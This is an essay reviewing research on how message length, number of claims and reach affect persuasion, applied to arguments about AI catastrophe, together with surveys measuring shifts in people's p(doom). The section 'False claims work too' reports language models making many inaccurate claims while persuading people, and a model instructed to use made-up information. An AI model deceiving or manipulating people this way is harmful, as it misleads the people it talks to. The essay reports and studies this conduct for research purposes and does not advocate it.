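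The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for people. In one version, 61% chose the single disease even though it was less probable than having both of the other two. When she told a new group how many aliens had both, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a weaker effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. These results give some support to Carlsmith's practice of giving the combined probability of his premises as well as a number for each.

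People on both sides of the AI debate offer single-cause explanations. A believer may say that the cleverer species always wins, and a sceptic may say that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Both explanations have an advantage over one in which several moderately important things happen together. The comparison with Lombrozo's study is loose, because her students explained symptoms they could already see, whereas p(doom) is a forecast.

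A long argument can also feel simple. In four experiments reported in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people care about how many causes an explanation leaves unexplained, rather than how many it has in total. By this measure, a chain of events that all follow from one cause is simple. Much of the main case for AI catastrophe has that form, because most of its steps follow from the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals.

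The preference for simplicity also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, compared three arrangements. The preference was strongest in the arrangement closest to Treda's case, where either one cause or two explained two independent effects. It was modest when either one cause or two explained a single effect, and it reversed in the third arrangement.

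### Shorter posts

None of these experiments changed a message's length while keeping its meaning. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019) did this in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, using 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters. They paid people to shorten each tweet to eight different lengths without losing important information. Other people then answered three questions about the content from the short version alone. If they got one wrong, someone else shortened the tweet again. Keeping the meaning was practically impossible at the shortest length, under a fifth of the original, so the researchers dropped the requirement there.

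Finally, 623 raters compared the edited tweets with the originals and guessed which would get more retweets, casting 27,000 votes. Because editors can fix mistakes while shortening a tweet, the comparison included a version only one to five characters shorter than the original. This light edit beat the original for 65% of the tweets, so shorter versions had to win more often than that to show a benefit from brevity.

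Shortening messages helped, but only up to a point. Cuts of 10 to 20% did best on average, and cuts beyond about 30 to 40% did no better than light editing. One tweet, about recovering from addiction with the help of the television series *Buffy*, shows why. A version cut by less than a fifth won 75% of the votes against the original. The shortest version, "Addiction can heal with shared secrets", left out *Buffy* and most of what was personal to the writer, and won 34%. Raters who preferred a short version tended to mention its directness, while those who preferred the original tended to mention its information and emotion.

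The raters only guessed at other people's behaviour. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which the majority of 39 such raters picked the more widely shared of two messages 73% of the time. The guesses are therefore useful evidence about sharing, but not about belief, since people also share posts they find funny or infuriating.

Studies of actual retweets conflict on whether shorter tweets do better. When Tan and colleagues compared pairs of tweets by the same user with the same link, the longer one tended to do better. Gligorić and colleagues studied Twitter's 2017 change in its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and found that tweets people had shortened to fit the old limit did slightly better.

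The experiment supports cutting a wordy post by a sixth, but it provides much less evidence about replacing a book with a sentence, which removes more than 99% of the words and most of the argument.

### Reach

The strongest case for short messages may be that more people see them. A message's total effect is roughly:

total effect = people reached × share who finish × average shift per finisher

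Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short post reaches 1,000,000 people, 90% of them finish it, and it raises their average p(doom) by half a percentage point. A long essay reaches 10,000 people, 70% finish, and their average rises by 6 points. If one person moving by one point counts as one unit, the totals are:

- Short post: 1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 450,000
- Long essay: 10,000 × 0.7 × 6 = 42,000

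The essay is twelve times as persuasive per finisher, but the post has more than ten times the total effect. Whether that remains true depends on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Short post | Long essay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450,000 | 42,000 |
| The essay shifts each finisher by 12 points | 450,000 | 84,000 |
| The essay reaches 150,000 people | 450,000 | 630,000 |
| The post shifts each finisher by only 0.04 points | 36,000 | 42,000 |
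| Months later, 5% of the post's effect and 60% of the essay's remain | 22,500 | 25,200 |

To match the short message, the essay would need to move each person who finishes it by more than 64 points, so better writing alone would hardly be enough. It could match the short message much more easily by reaching about 107,000 people.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message that spreads widely will therefore usually have more effect than an excellent one that doesn't.

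This is an argument for reaching many people, and brevity is only one way to do that. Most short posts reach almost nobody. The 22-word statement on extinction also had famous signatories. Interviews and reviews can carry a long book's argument to many people who haven't read it, though most of them will get only a shortened version.

Experiments also tend to overstate how well long formats work, because they pay people to finish. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed British political issues with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes. The paper acknowledges that such long conversations are hard to get outside a paid survey. If only 10% of the essay's readers finished it when nobody paid them, its total would fall from 42,000 to 6,000.

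How long an effect lasts could matter as much as its initial size. In a follow-up to the same experiment five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. So fifteen minutes of attention can have a lasting effect, but does not always. The experiment did not test one-sentence messages, and the 5% and 60% in the table are guesses.

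A longer text may also persuade for poor reasons. According to *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time*, people often shift further towards a message the longer they are exposed to it, though less so when they are thinking hard. Some of the essay's 6 points could therefore come from readers spending half an hour with its conclusion rather than from its arguments.

The comparison depends on the size of the post's effect, which is the hardest number to measure. Suppose people's answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points (a standard deviation of 25). An experiment would then need roughly 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the essay's 6-point effect, and about 39,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting the post's half-point effect. A smaller study could easily miss the post's effect, so someone who claims that a slogan moves a million people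 by half a point is usually guessing.

The post can also bring readers to the essay. If it links to the essay and 1% of the people it reaches follow the link, the essay gains 10,000 readers, which doubles its audience. If these new readers finish the essay at the same rate as the first group and respond the same way, 7,000 more people will read the whole argument and the essay's total effect will double to 84,000.

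## How the number of claims changes a message's effect

The comparison between the post and the essay assumed that a longer message is more persuasive to those who finish it. Experiments on other subjects mostly support this when the added length contains more claims, and they are the best evidence against the belief that a few plain sentences persuade more than a long case. These experiments were about university exams, British politics, charity and shampoo, so the results may not apply to AI catastrophe, a frightening subject on which nobody can look up the answer.

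### Three arguments or nine

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students a message in favour of a new exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, Petty and Cacioppo used a pilot survey to choose the strong and weak arguments, and made sure both kinds were about equally easy to understand. The students rated the exam on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

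Students who would not have to take a proposed exam supported it more after nine arguments for it than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who would have to take the exam were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three strong ones, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones.

Petty and Cacioppo explain this pattern with their elaboration likelihood model (*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, 1986). Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments that bear on an issue. People are more likely to do this if they are able to and have a reason to, such as being affected by the outcome. Distraction, ignorance of the subject and a confusing text make it harder.

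People who are willing and able to think about a message take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They judge the proposal by examining the arguments and comparing them with what they already know. People who lack the will or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The routes are two ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere in between. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, the US Treasury Secretary gives a speech in favour of a tax reform. One listener works out their own tax under the new rules, while another just trusts the speaker or rejects anything that raises taxes.

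According to the model, opinions that people reach by the central route should also last longer, predict their behaviour better and be more resistant to opposing arguments.

If the model is right, the same list of arguments about AI will affect readers differently. Someone who skims AI Impacts' ten arguments may notice little except how many there are. Someone who is deciding whether to change career because of them will probably check each one and find the weak ones. The date in a warning may matter too, since Petty and Cacioppo changed the stakes just by changing the exam's date. A catastrophe "by 2070" is a bit like the exam in ten years, and one within three years is more like the exam next year. Writers who stress that the danger is close may therefore get more careful readers, which helps them only if their arguments are good.

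### Is it foolish to count?

In a later presentation, Petty (2020) described people counting the items of information instead of evaluating them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) point out in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that anyone who follows such a rule will find long messages more persuasive than short ones and will mostly miss differences in quality, which take careful reading to notice.

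Judging a claim by the number of arguments for it is not completely unreasonable. True claims probably have more arguments in their favour than false ones, on average, so a high count may slightly raise the odds that a claim is true. But a determined advocate can find nine arguments for nearly anything. Once readers know that the writer set out to fill a book, they can infer very little from the number of arguments in it.

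In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. They argue that people treat a speaker's expertise or a long list of claims as evidence and draw a conclusion from it, much as they do from an argument. On this view, judging a message by its number of claims is an ordinary inference from a weak premise, which fits well with how Bayes' rule treats it.

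An older experiment is also hard to reconcile with the 1984 results. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable person. Some expected to discuss the topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. These readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. The others were swayed by the likeable speaker and unaffected by the number of arguments. In Petty and Cacioppo's study, by contrast, the number of arguments swayed the indifferent students. One possible explanation is that Chaiken's less motivated readers had an easier cue, since deciding whether a speaker seems nice is quicker than counting arguments.

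*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) criticises Petty and Cacioppo for defining strong arguments by the favourable thoughts they produce. Given that definition, it is not very surprising that people who think hard prefer strong arguments, and the experiments can't show that careful readers prefer sound ones. Petty and Cacioppo themselves say that careful thinking is sometimes biased towards a person's existing opinion. A committed believer and a committed sceptic could both study the case for AI catastrophe for hours and disagree about which of its arguments are weak.

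### Conversations full of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 76,977 British adults, whereas most early experiments on persuasion involved at most a few hundred people. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement out of 100 with a statement before and after. The model argued for a set position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

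Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. The next best strategy beat this plain instruction by only 1.37 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before giving arguments, two techniques well regarded by campaigners, both did worse than the plain instruction. Information about the individual listener increased persuasion by less than half a point.

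Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed closely with those professional fact-checkers made for a sample. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 extra points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76 (1 would be perfect), with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, but eight strategies are too few to show how close the relationship is.

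The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so a model that tries to be informative may also persuade by sounding more serious or picking better arguments. One of their results suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. They trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a listener most, then had it choose among a dozen candidates at every turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points of the increase, and the rest presumably came from choosing better replies.

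Hackenburg and colleagues also compared talking to a model with reading a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. This difference has several possible causes. A conversation contains more words and claims, takes more time (nine minutes on average), and lets the model answer the person's actual objections.

The short message also compares better with the conversation than the percentages suggest. If a gain of 2.94 points is a 41% increase, GPT-4o's message moved people by about 7.2 points and its conversation by about 10.1. The 200-word message therefore had about 70% of the conversation's effect and takes only about a minute to read. The conversation is clearly better for a campaigner who can hold an audience for nine minutes, but the message is the better choice if the audience will leave after one.

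### An AI at human speed

In a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and a different group of colleagues tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders. The strongest were 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's views by about 6 points more than they did.

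One obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tried to narrow the gap by changing both the AI's replies and the debaters'.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

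The researchers then told the AI to write replies about as long as the debaters' and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. With these restrictions, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The table gives the averages from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its claim counts for the debaters are rough, calculated from the 1.6 claims, or 54%, that coaching added.

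| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them made the AI lose the 4.2 points. During a 92-second wait for an answer, a listener has time to think of objections or lose interest. It may also be hard to question any of 294 words that arrive at once. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test long replies that arrive slowly, short ones that arrive at once, and long ones that contain few claims.

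Some indirect evidence suggests that the claims mattered. After the restriction, listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the AI more humanlike. In a statistical model that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was the better predictor of the persuasive effect. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

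That last figure is impressive, but the restricted AI in the table is an exception. It made over twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their few claims well, or perhaps good debaters have skills that counting facts doesn't measure. Either way, tripling the number of facts in a short message won't necessarily improve it as much as the overall pattern suggests.

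### What shorter replies lost

These experiments are evidence against short messages, but they also show that an AI can write far less and keep most of its persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation (294 words in each of about 6.5 replies), and the restricted AI wrote about 350. The restricted AI used over 80% fewer words and made about two thirds fewer claims, but its persuasive effect was only about 30% smaller, at just under 10 points compared with nearly 14. It evidently cut padding before facts, because the number of claims per hundred words rose from about 1.9 to 3.4.

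The first claims also seem to be worth more than later ones. At the earlier study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost the AI 7.5 points, far more than the 4.2 it lost. The results look more like a curve on which each doubling adds the same amount:

37 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.1, or about 1.6 doublings

4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

On this curve, going from three claims to six helps as much as going from thirty to sixty. The estimate is crude because it rests on two conditions that also differed in length and speed, but it suggests that three extra facts may add a lot to a bare warning about AI and very little to a long report.

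Nobody yet knows why more claims persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans* gives three possibilities. Each claim might add a little persuasive force, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or the number itself might make the case look strong. These imply different advice for someone explaining AI risk. If each claim adds a little, they should present all the good evidence they have. If most people respond to a single argument, it would be quicker to ask what the listener doubts and address only that. If people are just impressed by the number, a long case can persuade them without leaving them any better informed.

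### False claims work too

Listeners were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners were persuaded about as much, and felt they had learned as much, whether the claims were accurate or not.

The 2025 experiments show how this can encourage inaccuracy that no one intends. An automatic fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conversations Hackenburg and colleagues could identify, the models shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and about 30% of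 the models' claims were inaccurate.

Lying did not itself make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better than when it used the ordinary information strategy. Persuasion also didn't increase with the number of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. The models apparently became less accurate because they made so many claims, and the inaccuracy didn't make them less persuasive. An honest writer can therefore expect a true claim to persuade as well as a false one, but has to spend time finding it.

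Persuasiveness is therefore an unreliable sign that an argument about AI is good. Few readers can check what a model did in a laboratory's safety test, or whether a forecaster's past predictions came true. A pamphlet with twenty such claims would probably persuade more people than one with five, even if several of the extra fifteen were wrong, whether it argued that AI is dangerous or that the danger is imaginary.

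### How long it lasts, and what people do

Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The earlier study found a smaller loss after one month, when 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be just a demand effect. It also counts a little against the idea that the AI just overwhelmed people. If its long, fast replies had stopped them from thinking, their new opinions should have faded unusually quickly, according to the elaboration likelihood model. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. Both figures are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion.

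They are also low enough to change the comparison between the post and the essay, which used a guess that the essay would keep 60% of its effect. If the essay keeps 14%, as these conversations did, its total falls from 42,000 to about 5,900. The post would then have the larger total if it kept more than about 1.3% of its effect.

Adding facts to a message may change people's opinions more than their actions. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. For a final experiment on donations to Save the Children, the researchers therefore gave the AI the narrower instruction to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised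 them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

So a campaign about AI catastrophe might need one kind of information to change what people think, such as what current systems can do, and another to get them to write to a politician, such as what a letter achieves. The experiments give no reason to expect that thirty facts about current systems would prompt as many people to write as three facts about what letters achieve.

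### When a longer list persuades less

Each message in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment used only strong or only weak arguments, so it could not show what happens when a writer adds weak arguments to strong ones. Psychologists later tested this with another message about exams, varying the number of each kind separately. Earlier tests had given conflicting results, but in this one the weak arguments clearly made the message less persuasive. This is called the dilution effect, and it seems to occur because people average their good and bad reactions into one impression. Suppose a reader gives two arguments 8 out of 10 each. A third argument that gets 2 raises the total from 16 to 18 but lowers the average from 8 to 6.

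By Bayes' rule, it is usually a mistake to become less convinced of a claim when a weak argument is added to strong ones. For someone who starts at 10%, two independent arguments with likelihood ratios of 3 raise the probability of the claim to 50%. A third with a ratio of 1.1 should raise it to 52%. One good reason to lower it instead is that people normally present their best arguments. If a well-informed writer relies on a dubious anecdote about a chatbot, a reader may reasonably suspect that the writer had nothing better.

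A long list can also make people wary of the person who wrote it. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala, 2025) describes how giving many arguments makes someone seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. These impressions presumably have opposite effects, since people tend to believe experts and resist those trying to persuade them. A famous AI scientist has little to gain from seeming more expert, so a long list may mainly reduce people's trust in them, whereas it might make an unknown writer more persuasive overall. Rinaldo, in *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, advises presenters to discuss their case with the group beforehand. They can then report what the group has already worked out, without seeming to argue.

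The best-known attempt to find the right number of claims comes from advertising. Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson (2014) showed 296 people advertisements for a cereal, a shampoo, a restaurant, an ice cream parlour and a politician, each with one to six claims. In the shampoo example given in Marketing Week's *For product claims, three is the magic number*, the shortest version said only that it made hair cleaner, and the longest that it made hair "cleaner, stronger, healthier, softer, shinier and fuller". People liked the products best with three claims. With more than three, their interest turned into scepticism, according to Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014).

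People who favour short messages sometimes cite this result, even though a single claim did worst. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* explains that people treat three of something as a complete set, and take a fourth claim as a sign that the advertiser is trying too hard. They do this only if they think the source wants to persuade them and have enough attention to spare to notice. Priceonomics describes an experiment in which Shu and Carlson tested the first condition by comparing claims on a cereal packet with similar claims from an independent source. In a debate about AI, a company that sells the technology and a campaigner who wants to ban it are both like the cereal packet, because people can see that they want to persuade. A statistics office could probably list as many facts as it liked without seeming to try too hard.

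A longer appeal can make people more suspicious. Influence at Work, a consultancy, describes an experiment in which people read two selfish reasons to donate to charity, two unselfish ones, or all four. Those who read all four were much less willing to give, and said they could see that someone was trying to influence them. The number of reasons may not fully explain the result, because the longer appeal also mixed two motives that clash. Someone who argues both that AI might kill everyone and that worrying about it is good for one's career risks the same reaction.

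Marketing researchers do not agree on the best number of arguments. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, expects the benefit of extra arguments to depend on the type of product.

The shampoo and politics experiments counted different things as claims, which may explain why a fourth claim can put people off a shampoo while an AI that makes 37 claims about politics persuades better than one that makes 12. "Shinier" is a separate reason to buy the shampoo, given without evidence. Most of the AI's 37 claims were probably facts supporting far fewer reasons, and the AI could choose them in response to what the listener had just said. A writer might therefore do best with two or three reasons to worry about AI, or not to, and many facts supporting each. None of these experiments tested that directly, but researchers could do so by giving one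 group three reasons with ten facts each and another group ten reasons with three facts each, so that both messages had thirty facts and were about the same length.

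## What happened when the public was shown arguments about AI catastrophe

In at least five studies, researchers and campaigners have given members of the public arguments about AI catastrophe and measured how their opinions changed. Three of these studies took place before 2025 and are now out of date, because the public has heard much more about AI since then. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and only about 7% mentioned AI.

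People who take the danger seriously ran all five studies, and in at least three they tested arguments they had written or presented themselves. None of the studies gave people an article arguing that the danger is exaggerated, so they can't show whether reassurance works better or worse than warning.

### Essays and news stories

The oldest of the five is Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He assigned each of about 3,000 readers of his blog an essay based on the last digit of their birth date. Four of the essays were about the dangers of AI, and a fifth, the control, discussed whether we live in a simulation. He removed the writers' names from the essays. Of the readers, 70% said they had finished their essay.

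The main question was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.5 points, and all the groups that had read about AI were significantly more concerned than the control group. The differences between the four essays were small enough to be due to chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument:

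| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays emphasised different steps in the argument, but Alexander could not detect that readers changed their answers more on the steps their essay emphasised. He suggested that people who become more worried in general may raise their answers to every question, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, the probabilities people give for each step partly reflect their overall worry, so multiplying them together is less informative than it looks.

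The main weakness is that these people already liked Alexander's writing, and 60% of them already knew the debate fairly well. One commenter suggested that some were just being polite to a writer they admired. Alexander had guarded against one kind of demand effect by asking only half of them for their opinion beforehand. Both halves gave similar answers afterward, but that does not rule out politeness. Another commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second, so those who came back may have been unusually interested in the subject.

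The Existential Risk Observatory studied strangers instead. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in surveys, and gave each group of 50 a single news article or video. In its first round, in December 2022, 500 American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century. Their average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A second round in April 2023 tested seven items on 350 Americans, with these approximate results:

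| Item | Change in average probability of extinction (points) | Change in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |

The items rank differently in the two columns. Both pieces in Time raised concern by the same amount, but Yudkowsky's raised the estimated probability almost three times as much as the other. The Fox News video had a fairly large effect on probability but the smallest effect on concern. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that a few people with very large changes raised the average for the video, because the median changed much less.

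Neither round had a control group, so an unknown part of each increase comes from the demand effect and from being asked twice. Nobody followed up to see how much of the change lasted.

### One paragraph at a time

In 2024, AI Impacts tested arguments much shorter than an essay. Over four rounds, it asked about 570 Americans to estimate the chance that very advanced AI, if people develop it, would drive humanity extinct or take away much of humanity's power. Each person then read one short argument and answered the question again. Before reading, their average p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%. The average is higher than the Observatory's 13.5%, but AI Impacts' question had no time limit, assumed that the AI gets built, and counted outcomes short of extinction.

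In the main round, which had about 500 participants, the arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Some 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If the arguments had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large, roughly 100 people against 75, about one time in fifteen.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI could contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was the third worst at raising p(doom). Overall, its results looked much like those of the real arguments. People may have rated it highly because it is a good argument about music. If so, "How compelling was this?" is a poor question, and researchers should not use the answers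 to choose between messages.

How people entered their answers also affected the results. With a slider, their answers shifted more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. With buttons for ranges such as 1–5%, their initial probabilities were much lower. Since each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, its exact place in the ranking means little. AI Impacts described the survey as small and scrappy.

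AI Impacts got its clearest result in the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If people were equally likely to go up or down, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average p(doom) rose. The same argument can therefore worry or reassure people, depending on whether counterarguments follow it.

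The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which seems strange when campaigners rely on it so often. A likely reason is that the paragraph suggested experts put the probability at around 5%. Suppose that readers trust the experts as much as themselves and move halfway towards 5%:

| Reader's first estimate | Estimate after reading "5%" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | +2 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
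| 11% | 8% | −3 |
| 24% | 14.5% | −9.5 |
| 50% | 27.5% | −22.5 |

Since the median participant started at 11%, most would lower their estimates. That would be a sensible response to the information, and the paragraph would have persuaded them, though in the opposite direction from what a campaigner wants. A sceptic who started at 1% would become more worried after reading the same sentence.

Readers' reactions also depend on which expert figure they see. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high numbers. Quoting the mean will lead fewer readers to lower their own estimates than quoting the median, though both figures are accurate. The 22-word statement avoids this problem because it reports that experts are worried without giving a number.

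Expert opinion did better in a pilot study that asked about concern instead of probabilities. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts and say how it had affected their concern. The texts covered expert opinion, AI that takes its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a gradual loss of control told as a story. Expert opinion came second, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

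Overall, 79% of Wilson's readers said they had become more concerned, but he did not measure their concern before they read the text and had no control group. They could choose from three answers that meant "more concerned" and only one that meant "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. In AI Impacts' main round, where people had to give a number twice, only 20% gave a higher number the second time.

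### An hour at Harvard

The most recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience when Soares presented his and Yudkowsky's book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

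About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that outsiders mostly leave the companies alone. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the 6-point rise in the mean is a better summary of how much the event persuaded people. Participants answered by choosing a range, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, whose midpoint is 20 points higher. A median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle cross the boundary, and 61% of the participants chose the same range both times.

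| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and no self-described expert moved up. Bayes' rule partly justifies this pattern, since the arguments were new only to the newcomers. But newcomers also find it hardest to think of objections, so they would move further even if the arguments were bad. The table doesn't separate these explanations, and its first and last rows are based on nine people who moved up and two who moved down. In Alexander's experiment, readers with little knowledge moved up by 0.8 points and readers overall by 0.5, a difference that could have been chance.

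The audience also became more confident in its answers, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity and updated their beliefs. It could equally be the easiness effect, since an hour is a short time in which to become much surer about humanity's future.

The attendees were also unusual, in that they had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived with an average estimate of about 50%. There was no control group, and the audience answered the survey just after listening for an hour to Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study. The paper acknowledges the self-selection and the possible social pressure. The survey's anonymity reduced that pressure but could not remove it.

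Still, the audience at the event moved up even though Kestin raised objections, while AI Impacts' readers moved down when they saw counterarguments. One possible reason is that Soares could answer each objection on the spot, whereas the survey included no replies to the counterarguments.

### The one-sentence statement in polls

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and compared the answers with earlier polls:

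| Who was asked | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before it | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same people, after it | March 2026 | 96% |

The 70% shows that most voters were willing to agree with the sentence. It doesn't prove that a single sentence can win over the public, as is sometimes claimed, because voters may have held that opinion before they read it, and the poll had no control group to rule this out. Nobody has explained the large gap between the voters and the students.

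A rough alternative is to compare public opinion before and after the statement came out on 30 May 2023. In Britain, the share of people who considered AI one of the main threats to human survival rose 10 points. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) linked the rise to headlines about the statement, but also mentioned ChatGPT, which had caught the public's attention over the same period and could have caused the rise by itself.

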